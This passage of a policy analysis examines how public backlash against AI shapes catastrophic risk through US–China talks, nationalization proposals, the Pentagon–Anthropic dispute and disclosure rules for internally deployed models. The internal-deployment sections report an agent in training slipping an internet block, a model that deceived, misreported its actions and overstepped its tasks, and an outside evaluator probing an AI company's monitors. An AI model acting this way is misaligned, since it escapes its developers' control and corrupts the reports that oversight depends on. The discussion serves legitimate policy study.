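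The Trump administration mostly treats the lead as something to keep. Bessent thinks the best defence against dangerous Chinese systems is for American developers to stay at the frontier, and Trump, who prefers to call AI "super intelligence", said that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd). If companies think the same way, they will not use a longer lead for much testing unless a law requires it. The backlash could help to pass that law, so it might shorten American developers' lead but make them use the rest better. In the six-month example, a law that made the developer do all four months of safety work would be worth a two-month delay.

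Racing also leaves less time for safety research everywhere, including in China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the objection that racing would make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on essential safety research. Such research could shorten final safety work. If it cut that work from four months to two, the American developer would have room for a four-month delay even if its rival changed nothing.

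That is a reason to reduce racing by both countries, but a backlash in only one may not do that, because the other might speed up once it sees a chance to win.

### The US–China dialogue

An agreement between the United States and China could remove most of the problem, since Chinese developers would slow down as well. Large majorities in competitive American states and districts favour international treaties on AI, so public pressure might help produce one. The talks that began in September 2026 are a test of how far such an agreement could go.

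That month, Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, held the first AI dialogue as part of their countries' trade talks, according to World Journal. After Xi's visit to Washington, both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The official statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) describe the dialogue as an exchange of views on "risks and benefits" and don't commit either country to slowing anything down.

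An incident channel could still stop an accident from turning into a conflict. If an American AI agent broke into Chinese computers by itself, for example, a quick explanation might persuade the Chinese government that it was not under attack. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share.

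Domestic anger could build support for rules on reporting AI incidents. Some US state laws already require frontier developers to report serious incidents, and the FRONTIER Act would do so nationally. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But no written statement from the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. Even if both countries kept the agreement, they could still train more powerful systems as fast as they liked.

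The United States and China scheduled another round of the AI dialogue for 27 November. Their armed forces are also talking more, including at a meeting on crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November (The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026)). If these contacts reduce hostility, then under the racing model they would lower the risk a little, even without a formal limit on AI.

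The chip controls that could preserve an American lead might also make it harder to agree with China on a slower pace. The American rule on overseas data centres came out three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China threatened countermeasures. The trade truce between the two countries runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

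There is little evidence that voters caused any of this progress. The September announcement followed the summer's AI incidents and weeks of calls for regulation from prominent people in technology and politics. It also suited both leaders, who wanted calmer trade relations. Wu Xinbo, an international relations scholar at Fudan University, told the Global Times that the midterms had not changed Trump's basic approach to China. Trump said after the Shenzhen meeting that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but he also opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

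McGuire thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship can bear. The racing model suggests why a stronger deal is difficult. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on that model, gives a formula for each team's expected payoff. For two fully hostile teams that know each other's capabilities, with µ at 0.5, it comes to about 0.08 each if they race and 0.5 each if they are completely safe. But these payoffs are averaged over which team turns out to be ahead. A fully hostile runner-up gets nothing when the leader wins, however safely, so it has no reason to sign a deal that keeps it in second place.

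If voters forced American developers to slow down unconditionally, China would have even less reason to offer anything in return. A law could preserve some bargaining power by setting basic safety rules immediately and bringing in stricter limits on training only when China adopts limits that inspectors can check.

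## Whether backlash leads to nationalization and a security race

Voters who distrust AI companies may want the government to take control of them. Nationalization means government ownership or direction of AI development, from partial control over private firms to a single state-run project. It would lower catastrophic risk if officials were more careful than the companies, and raise it if they used their control to race China or keep themselves in power.

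Public anger could lead to nationalization and a security race in two ways. Voters might demand that politicians take AI away from billionaires. Or politicians who want AI to keep advancing might respond to the anger by calling AI a matter of national security, which would make it harder for a town or state to obstruct its development.

Either route can begin without a government seizing a company. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, counts equity stakes, export controls and dependence on government contracts as early forms of nationalization, and concludes that nationalization has already begun. That definition is very broad, since an export control doesn't let officials decide how a company tests its systems. But Kalash is right that a government can gain control gradually, and people who support an early step may not want the later ones.

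### Degrees of control

The table lists forms of control from weakest to strongest and describes how each would normally work in the United States, though a particular law could change the details.

| Form | What the government does | Who decides on safety | Who can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties | Makes developers disclose tests and accidents | The company | The company in court, and anyone who reads the published reports |
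| Licences | Grants or refuses permission to train or release a system | A regulator | The company on appeal, and outsiders if the regulator holds hearings |
| Compelled priorities | Makes a company fill government orders before others | The company, within the government's deadlines | The company in court, probably after it has complied |
| Public shareholding | Owns shares, sometimes with votes or board seats | The company's managers and board | Other shareholders, Congress and the courts |
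| Direction of private laboratories | Sets research goals and rules for private staff | Officials, with the company's advice | The company, unless officials classify the details, and employees who resign |
| Single state project | Runs frontier development itself | The project's head and the president | Congress and internal inspectors, if the project lets them see its work |

The state safety laws in California, New York and Illinois mostly require reporting. The Defense Production Act of 1950 already lets a president put defence orders ahead of other orders. No American law requires a licence to train a frontier system, though the FRONTIER Act's emergency power to suspend such a system would have a similar effect.

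Licensing probably offers the best balance, because a regulator can block a dangerous system, and both the company and the public can challenge the regulator's decision. A reporting requirement can't stop such a system by itself. The head of a state project could stop one immediately, but few people could compel that decision.

### Taking AI from billionaires

Senator Bernie Sanders made the most ambitious ownership proposal of 2026. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he argued that these companies had built AI from the creative work of millions of people without paying them, so the public should share in the ownership. On 18 June he introduced a bill that would require AI companies with more than $200 million in annual AI sales to pay a one-time tax by giving half of their shares to a public fund.

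A seven-member commission would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would nominate the members from a list Congress provides, and the Senate would confirm them. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, estimates that the fund could start by paying every American more than $1,000 a year.

Public hostility clearly played a part in this bill. Sanders presents it as a way to stop a few "oligarchs" from deciding AI's future, and Fortune (2026) connects it to Americans' growing disillusionment with AI. Sanders also wants the public to be able to slow AI down, and in his article he mentions the fear that AI smarter than people could act independently, with catastrophic consequences. The commissioners would have to promote public safety along with worker welfare, fair competition and environmental goals, according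 to the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary*.

The commission might still have little control over safety. Shareholders normally vote on directors and mergers, not on whether to start a training run. With half of the votes, the commission could block a shareholder decision but not force one through. Sanders promised in his article that the public would have equal representation on company boards, which would be more useful because directors can question a decision to release a system.

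The dividend could also turn voters against a pause. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) points out that even a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company is worth $60 billion, so the government would gain by helping the company grow. Under Sanders's bill, every household would gain too, and a family of four would lose about $2,000 a year if a pause halved the dividend. Congress could reduce this conflict of interest by letting one body manage the money and another block unsafe systems.

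Mollenkamp (2026) notes in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* that the bill was unlikely to become law under the Republicans. Democrats have since won Congress, but President Trump could veto the bill. He prefers much smaller stakes. In an interview with TIME, he firmly rejected nationalizing the leading AI companies but said he might buy shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*.

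OpenAI had already discussed giving the government a 5% stake, as Abdullahi (2026) reports in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*. By June, Sam Altman had been promoting public stakes to the administration for about a year. Axios' *Trump* (2026) suggests that some industry leaders, and apparently the president, expect people to like AI more if they share in its profits. Kalash similarly argues that a limited public stake could give unpopular companies "political cover".

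But the Trump administration has also taken stakes in many companies that few voters are angry about. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counts 43 deals involving shares or rights to buy them, in industries that include chips, minerals and quantum computing. The largest chip deal, a 9.9% stake in Intel, dates from August 2025, before AI became a major election issue. Hostility to AI may therefore better explain how Trump and the companies promote the idea than why he wants the shares.

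The US government's stake in Intel came without a board seat, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. A similar stake in OpenAI would give officials a financial reason to want faster growth but no formal say over safety. It might also calm voters who would otherwise demand a safety law. Catastrophic risk could therefore be higher than if the government held no stake.

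Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026) objects to both kinds of ownership: "The right calls it national security. The left calls it democracy." The two would differ for safety, although the magazine thinks their results are the same. Sanders's commission could vote against a company's plans, while the holder of an Intel-style stake would have much less influence. But the arguments from national security and democracy can support each other. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) calls AI a "weapon of mass destruction" that can't be left to oligarchs, and someone who accepts that description may well decide that the armed forces should have it.

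### Getting round local opposition

National security is a convenient argument against a town's refusal to host a data centre. Residents can weigh noise and water use against local jobs, but they will find it harder to justify refusing if the president says the country needs the data centre to stay ahead of China.

The Trump administration has several ways to weaken local opposition. Public hostility is a direct cause of its plan to allow data centres on public land. The permitting law that Trump signed in December has a broader purpose, since it also covers other energy and infrastructure projects. Neither the plan nor the law appears to override a town's zoning decisions.

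Trump has also tried to make people less angry. In late July his administration updated its Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which calls on AI companies to "build, bring, or buy" their own power so that household bills don't rise, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says the US leads the AI race with China*. If the pledge works, it will remove one of the strongest local objections without giving residents any say over frontier AI.

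Congress could go much further and pass a law letting companies build data centres over local objections, as it already does for interstate gas pipelines once a federal regulator has approved the route. This would be politically risky, and it would speed up frontier developers only a little at first, because local restrictions have delayed them so little.

The larger effect might be on the backlash itself. Jasmine Sun argued on jasmi.news that people who feel powerless "grasp at whatever leverage they can get", and a vote on a data centre is one of the few kinds of leverage most people have over AI. Taking that vote away could push them towards demands that are harder to satisfy, including public ownership.

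### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, named after Trump's preferred term for AI. The Force coordinates federal policy and reports to the president and his chief of staff. It won't build any AI systems, and Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* notes that the administration isn't presenting it as a conventional regulator. Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office.

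The Force has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and the role the government should play. It will also review how officials learn about AI breaches and recommend better responses "under existing authorities", according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*. So it may improve incident reporting, but its instructions don't suggest a new licensing system.

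Public hostility was probably a secondary factor. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) reports that lawmakers are under pressure from voters to slow AI and that the summer's accidents at OpenAI added to the concern. The Force is also supposed to consult consumers and religious organisations, which suggests that Trump wasn't concerned only with China. But the Force's main purpose is to keep America ahead. Clayton said that "the risk of not being first is high" and that being first would help the country deal with AI's other risks.

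The Justice Department formed its own task force to work with Clayton's. It announced the group on 5 November, two days after the midterms, but National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) dates the memorandum behind it to 13 October, so the election result didn't prompt the group's creation. Under the memorandum, the group is to advise on laws that promote AI "without burdensome regulation". The group also took over the unit that the department had set up to challenge state AI laws, according to The White Rabbit Report's *The Task Force Is Real* (2026), so the same office now handles federal security policy and opposition to state safety rules.

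### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was the clearest attempt to control a frontier developer in 2026, and it had little to do with public anger. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The company wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use its AI model, Claude, for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

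Negotiations failed, and in February the administration labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The label lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors using it for defence work. In June, Trump told Axios (2026) that he had briefly seen the company as a national security threat. By then the Commerce Department had imposed broad export controls on Anthropic.

Anthropic challenged the label in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In August a judge in San Francisco ruled against the government under a law about adversaries who might sabotage government systems. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label, two to one, under a broader law. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the case depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does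 it", though the judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions".

The Pentagon had a reasonable complaint. A commander needs to know whether software will work, and PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) says Claude had refused some government requests involving threat assessments and classified documents. Many people would also rather have an elected government than a company decide how the military uses its tools. But Congress could set limits on military use by law, so that neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic would decide alone.

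There is no sign that voters wanted the Pentagon to act. Some people angry about AI object to surveillance, so they would presumably support Anthropic's restrictions. A better explanation is Sun's description of AI as the Pentagon's reason to "lock in" control over private companies and technology with both civilian and military uses.

The dispute matters for catastrophic risk because it shows other developers that they may lose defence contracts if they keep safety restrictions like Anthropic's. Anthropic can still refuse military work, and the September ruling doesn't ban its products from the rest of the government. The restrictions in this case concerned weapons and surveillance, but the majority's reasoning might also cover a model that refused a task because its developer considered the task too dangerous.

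### Whether one project would be safer than several

A government that kept taking more control of AI could eventually merge the leading companies' work into one national project. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar guess that such a project would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, but they are very unsure.

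A single project would end racing between American companies, but this may help less than it seems to, because teams inside the project could still compete and regulators could limit racing between companies without merging them. Competition also has some safety benefits. Rivals examine each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible and try to sell safer products if customers can recognise them. A single project would lose much of that outside scrutiny.

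Nationalization could lengthen or shorten the American lead over China. Pooling American chips might lengthen it and leave more time to pause before the most dangerous stage. But bureaucracy could slow the project down, and China might merge its own developers or even blockade Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. The politics could matter as much as the length of the lead. If leaders created the project to beat China, using arguments like Clayton's about being first, they would find it hard to explain a pause later.

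A single project has fewer systems to protect and can use the government's best defences, so its model weights would be harder to steal, but it is also a more valuable target. Davidson and Hadshar think centralization is more likely to keep dangerous models from less capable thieves than from China, which has the skill and would have a stronger motive. The government could also provide or require better security at several private companies without merging them.

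The greatest danger is that whoever controls the project could seize power. When several companies develop AI, experts at one have the skill and a reason to expose misconduct at another. A single project would lack this scrutiny, making it easier to give an AI system a secret loyalty, meaning hidden instructions to serve one person or group. The project would also have little commercial reason to share its best systems, so the rest of society would have weaker tools to resist a takeover.

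Some readers of the analysis thought it undervalued centralization. One argued that every extra project is another chance to build a system that escapes human control. If each project has an independent 5% chance of doing so, one project carries a 5% risk and four carry about 19%. This is a serious argument for fewer projects, but companies that use similar methods would probably make similar mistakes, so the combined risk from four would be closer to 5%. A single project built to win a security race might also be more reckless than a private company, which would raise its risk above the assumed 5%.

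Another reader expected a central project to slow progress enormously. People who want a delay would welcome that, provided China didn't continue and take the lead.

Much of the disagreement comes from different estimates of how likely a loss of control is. Suppose a single project cuts that risk by a quarter but adds five percentage points to the chance that someone seizes power. If the risk of losing control starts at 8%, the cut removes two points and the total risk rises by about three, but if it starts at 40%, the cut removes ten points and the total falls by about five. Davidson and Hadshar put the risk from AI with the wrong goals below 10%, which is consistent with their concern about concentrated power. Someone who expects AI to escape control by default could accept nearly all of their reasoning and still want a single project.

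They also reject the claim that a single project is inevitable. Rising training costs may mean the market can support only a few developers, but if AI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can each cover their costs. A government can also protect its security interests through contracts and partnerships, without creating a single project. This matters for the backlash because campaigners sometimes have to decide whether to resist state control or accept it and try to improve it.

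### Which conditions make government control safer

Davidson and Hadshar think that whether a national project is good or bad matters more than whether there is one project or several. Four conditions would do the most to produce a good national project.

A nationalized AI project would be easier to stop under civilian control. An agency whose job is to prevent accidents can count a cancelled system as a success, whereas a military or intelligence agency may see it as falling behind a rival. An intelligence chief leads the Super Intelligence Force with help from a Pentagon official. Sanders's commission would be civilian, but the president would choose its members from a list supplied by Congress.

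**Legislative oversight** needs powers that Congress can use without the president's agreement, such as control of the project's budget and access to its test results. Novak expects the new Democratic majorities to start investigations in January (*DOJ Launches 'Super Intelligence' Task Force Because Apparently We're Still Doing This*). These investigations could expose misconduct, but if they become partisan hearings about Trump's allies, Congress might learn little about whether a model is safe.

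Independent evaluators would replace some of the scrutiny that rival companies now provide. They would need the right to test a system before the project's own staff relied on it, and to report to Congress as well as to the project's head, because otherwise an official who wanted to win the race could ignore them.

**Limits on military use** belong in a law, because the appeals court's ruling let the Pentagon exclude a company that insisted on them in a contract. Congress could, for instance, require a human decision before any use of lethal force and ban the project from monitoring Americans. Voters have a clear interest in these limits, so public anger is more likely to help secure them than to help with the details of model testing.

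The project's structure could also help. Davidson and Hadshar suggest having a central project train and test the basic models, but requiring it to share slightly weaker versions with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. The project then couldn't keep all of AI's benefits for itself, and outside experts would have systems good enough to check its work. Alternatively, several companies could continue developing AI, but each would need a central body's approval before training a much more capable system.

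All of these protections have to be in place before the project gets far ahead. Davidson and Hadshar had seen no convincing account of what would stop the project from ignoring its checks once it had enormous power. A Congress that nationalized AI in a hurry, after a disaster or an angry election, would probably settle who owned the companies first and provide for inspectors only in a later bill.

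## Whether backlash drives frontier AI out of public view

A company that expects an angry public reaction has some reason to keep its strongest AI systems to itself, publish less research and hide its plans for new data centres. Outsiders cannot inspect systems they don't know exist, so public hostility could raise catastrophic risk while seeming to reduce it, because people would see fewer new AI products. But hostility also helps to produce disclosure laws and investigations, which make secrets harder to keep.

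### Internal deployment and its dangers

Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own AI system inside the company. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025), a report from the safety research group Apollo Research, applies the term only to systems that nobody outside the company can use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) also applies it to publicly available models that do privileged work for their developer, such as AI research or generating training data. The broader definition is better for judging risk, because a model that customers use becomes more dangerous once it can also edit its successor's training data.

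Companies usually keep their strongest AI systems in-house for some time before announcing or releasing them. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking skills, on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it.

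During that time, a system may have fewer safeguards and more access than it will have later. Developers keep "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and may let a model read private code or start training runs. Delaney and colleagues worry that a model with goals its developers didn't intend could poison the data used to train the next one, and that an employee could use a helpful-only version to plan a cyberattack or develop a biological weapon. Either the model or the employee could also copy the model's weights out of the company, and whoever received them could remove any remaining safeguards.

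Internal deployment can also speed up AI research without outsiders noticing. A company uses its best model to help build a better one, then uses the better one to help build the next. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic reported Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive on average. Research probably didn't go four times as fast, since experiments still take time and compute. But if a hidden system only doubled the pace for six months, the company would be six months further ahead than outsiders expected, and a government would have six months less to prepare for its next system.

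An unreleased AI system has already acted without authorisation. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training got around a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring software alerted the company after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. The monitoring worked, which is reassuring, but two and a half hours could be far too long with a more capable agent. The public found out five days after it happened.

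### Why a company might release less

Stix and colleagues expect companies to keep more of their best systems internal, for two commercial reasons that would apply even without a public backlash. A company with a model that can do the work of scarce AI researchers may earn more by using it to speed up its own research than by having it answer customers' questions. Releasing the model would also let competitors use it to speed up their own research.

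Public hostility could add to these incentives. A chatbot for teenagers can anger parents and lead to lawsuits, while a model that writes training code attracts little attention outside the company. Many safety duties also begin only when a developer releases a model, so making those duties stricter gives developers more reason not to release. If companies respond to blocked data centres by putting research ahead of customers, the backlash will reduce the public's access to AI more than it slows frontier development.

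Releasing a model still brings in money, which most developers need to pay for the next one. So hostility seems more likely to delay releases, or restrict them to selected customers, than to end them.

A company may also say less about the systems it uses. Charnock and colleagues warn that disclosing a model's high autonomy "could attract public or regulatory scrutiny". This is close to a fear of backlash, but they describe it as a concern developers might have and give no case of a developer withholding information because of it. They suggest that developers publish summaries and give the details to regulators or trusted evaluators, but concede that a regulator might still object to what it learns.

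Secrecy also weakens one way public hostility might improve safety. Companies test public products partly to protect their reputations, and Stix and colleagues point out that this incentive is weaker for systems used only by staff. An unpopular company might therefore become more careful with its chatbot without taking more care with the internal system it uses to develop its next model.

Keeping a system internal protects people from some dangers, such as criminal misuse. Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview only to a small group of cybersecurity partners because it feared that a wide release would speed up attacks on operating systems and browsers. But Leicht warns that a safety movement could see it as a victory when companies keep advanced models to themselves, even though this can be counterproductive.

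Suppose a system adds four percentage points to the chance of catastrophe through public misuse and six through dangers inside the company. If the company keeps the system internal, the misuse risk falls to one point. The total then falls from ten points to seven if the internal danger stays the same, but rises above ten if the loss of outside scrutiny adds more than three points to that danger. Someone who fears loss of control more than misuse will probably expect the internal danger to matter more.

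### The case of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company can release less without developing less. OpenAI had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October 2026. It cancelled the release on 28 September because the model had failed internal safety tests, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". The model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond its authorised tasks without asking.

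The reported reason was therefore the test results, not public anger. The tests also showed that two of OpenAI's goals conflicted. Mint reports that Astra was less likely to give up on difficult tasks, but a persistent model may also keep going when it should stop and ask.

OpenAI reportedly kept the base model, the version from before the final stages of training, to train it further. Customers lost a product, but the company could still build on most of the work. The decision protected the public from Astra's faults, while the danger inside OpenAI depended on what its staff let the model do. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its actions could be much more dangerous with access to training code than one used only to plan holidays.

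A separate decision did interrupt development. By 25 September, OpenAI had paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models after the agent escaped onto the internet. That escape involved a different model. Anyone who judged progress by product launches could easily confuse the two decisions.

Astra is also a poor example of concealment, because OpenAI's head of safety systems publicly explained what was wrong with the model, which customers had never used. If critics treat such admissions only as proof that the company is dangerous, the next developer to cancel a release may give a vaguer reason.

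### Confidential data-centre deals

Data-centre developers often ask local officials to sign confidentiality agreements before telling them who will use a site. Developers have ordinary commercial reasons to do this, since landowners may raise their prices and competitors may learn where a company is expanding. But an agreement can also keep residents from organising until a project is nearly approved, and developers benefit more from that delay as opposition grows.

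This secrecy predates the current backlash. In 2021 the city of The Dalles, Oregon, went to court to stop *The Oregonian* from learning how much water Google's data centres used. The city gave up about a year later, and the records showed that the data centres used more than a quarter of its water. Secrecy can also make people angrier, because they may reasonably suspect that a company keeping its water use secret has something to hide. Greg Landsman's planned data-centre bill would also cover these secrecy agreements.

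The direct effect on catastrophic risk is probably small. It is hard to hide a building that uses as much electricity as a city, and its size gives outsiders a rough idea of how much compute it could hold. They can't see whether the chips are being used to serve customers or to train a dangerous system. A law requiring disclosure of the tenant's name and water use would help the neighbours but wouldn't show how the chips are used. Outsiders would face the same limits if a company responded to opposition by moving the project abroad.

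### What the rules require for unreleased systems

California, New York and the European Union all have rules that at least partly cover internal deployment. The California and New York columns show what large developers must do. The EU column includes the AI Act and the code of practice that explains how developers can comply with it.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | European Union |
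|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, for general-purpose models |
| Safety plan | Published, and must cover internal use | Published, and must cover internal use | High-level safety framework for the regulator |
| Regular reports on internal use | Confidential summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Confidential summary within 30 days of the end of each quarter, unless the state agrees to another schedule | Detailed model report due only when the model goes on the market |
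| Serious incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

Both states also require developers to warn the appropriate authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York requires large developers to register, according to the National Law Review, so the state at least knows which companies to question. California has no register, but its law protects some employees who report dangers, and New York's doesn't.

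The European rules are the least certain for a system that never goes on sale. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, think the AI Act would cover most models that a company connects to its own tools and uses. Even then, the European regulator would mainly see a general description of the company's safety process. The detailed report, which covers whether a model helps to develop other models, is due only when the model goes on the market. The code of practice binds only the companies that sign it, although others still have to show that they comply with the act.

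California came close to making much more public. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (August 2025) lists a section of SB 53 on publishing assessments of internal use. Lawmakers then removed these assessments from the public disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential, according to a California Legislature bill analysis. The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), exempts the summaries from public-records requests and limits access to officials who need to see them.

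Some confidentiality is sensible, because a published account of how a company watches for disloyal staff would help a disloyal employee avoid detection. Delaney and colleagues therefore recommend sending that part of a company's report only to regulators. But voters can't press a company about a report they can't read, so only officials can, and they may have little expertise in AI.

Those officials also receive only a summary of each assessment, without the test data behind it, and Kwon and Casper found no independent way for them to check it. Both states tell developers to review their safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. A developer could fine-tune a model every day, connect it to new tools every week, and treat each change as too small to report.

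Quarterly reports are also slow. If a New York developer starts using a system on 2 January 2027, its first summary isn't due until 30 April, almost four months later. Mythos Preview, by comparison, went from first internal use to public announcement in six weeks.

Incident reports are faster but cover less than their name suggests. In California, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A model's use of deception to escape its developer's monitoring counts even if nobody is hurt, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI could plausibly argue that the agent that reached a chatbot in September didn't meet that standard. A regulator that wants to act before a catastrophe needs to hear about escapes and thefts in which nobody was hurt.

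### How hostility can force disclosure

New York has connected disclosure with public resentment of technology companies. When Governor Kathy Hochul opened the registration website on 10 November 2026, a week after the midterms, she said the state's approach put communities above corporations. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that she had earlier criticised technology leaders for presenting their vision of AI as inevitable. The election may help explain why she was so keen to advertise the law, but it can't explain the law itself, because the legislature passed the original bill in 2025. An unpopular industry will also find it harder to get the law weakened.

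The state's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November. A new centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will evaluate advanced systems independently and help the state review developers' safety plans. The centre could fix part of the problem with unchecked summaries, provided companies let it test models before release.

Outside evaluators can find things that a company's own staff miss. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein, of the evaluation group METR, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic allowed the test, but a company can withdraw such permission if publicity about the results becomes too damaging, so a legal right of access would be more reliable. Whistleblowers and congressional investigations can expose what remains hidden,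 though usually after the event, and this would be harder if a state project classified its work.

Opposition to data centres could give governments more bargaining power over AI companies. Stix and colleagues suggest that companies might share information about their internal systems in return for access to energy and help with security. As local permits become harder to get, federal or state help with electricity becomes more valuable, so a government could ask for more disclosure in return. Residents who opposed the data centre might hate the deal, but it could reduce catastrophic risk more than sending the project to another county.

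### What would show that anger caused the secrecy

A company that discloses less after protests may be reacting to them, but it may also have a better model to protect or new evidence that the model is dangerous. The best evidence of a backlash motive would be internal documents showing that executives withheld something because they feared the public's reaction. Comparing similar counties could also help. If developers demanded stricter confidentiality in those with organised opposition, competition would be a poor explanation for the difference.

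The main cases here don't provide evidence that backlash drives frontier AI out of public view. California made its internal-use reports confidential in 2025, before AI became a major election issue. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking skills, and OpenAI cancelled Astra after failed tests and said so. The predictions by Stix and colleagues also date from 2025 and are based on competition. Public hostility may have contributed to some of the companies' decisions, but commercial and security reasons are enough to explain them.

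A cleaner test of whether backlash causes secrecy would use information that would embarrass a company without helping its rivals or attackers. Charnock and colleagues propose one disclosure that nearly fits, the share of changes to a company's training process that a human expert reviews. Rounded to the nearest ten per cent, this figure would give a competitor little help, but a low one would bring bad press. If several developers published it and then stopped after public criticism, with no new security threat to explain the change, fear of the public would be the most likely reason.

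## Blame and attacks directed at AI safety researchers and advocates

The public learns about many dangers inside AI companies from safety researchers, so it matters whether people trust them. Industry figures and government officials accuse safety advocates of spreading panic, while many people who dislike AI think the advocates belong to the industry. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good it can through careful calculation, supplied much of the early money and staff for AI safety. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes a former Biden administration official who said that people in Silicon Valley place effective altruists near the left-wing senator Elizabeth Warren, while the left in Washington thinks they are "the devil".

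The suspicion that advocates are close to the industry has some basis. Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the safety movement's most influential donors, were early investors in Anthropic, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. Jeffrey Ladish, who founded the safety nonprofit Palisade Research, used to work at Anthropic. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, compared the situation to one in which the founders of the three biggest oil companies were all extremely worried about climate change. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and criticises its safety practices, denies that advocates raise the alarm to help AI companies, but he sees a real risk that many are "too cozy" with the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt the companies much.

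People outside the AI field mostly don't see the distinctions that matter within it. Jasmine Sun wrote on jasmi.news that many people she talks to group OpenAI and Anthropic together as "Big Tech". To them, a researcher who chose Anthropic for its safety reputation may look like any other technology worker.

Campaign groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump accuse "doomers" of both holding back American progress and wanting rules that favour Anthropic. Anthropic did endorse most of the recent state safety laws, but OpenAI supported most of them too. Safety advocates also protested outside Anthropic's office in March 2026, which suggests they are not acting on the company's behalf.

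### The attacks on Sam Altman's home

In *Criminal Complaint*, FBI agent Villalobos (2026) alleges that at about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April 2026, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighbouring houses that Sam Altman owns in San Francisco. The top of a driveway gate caught fire. At about 5 a.m., he allegedly hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told security staff that he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there, and nobody was hurt.

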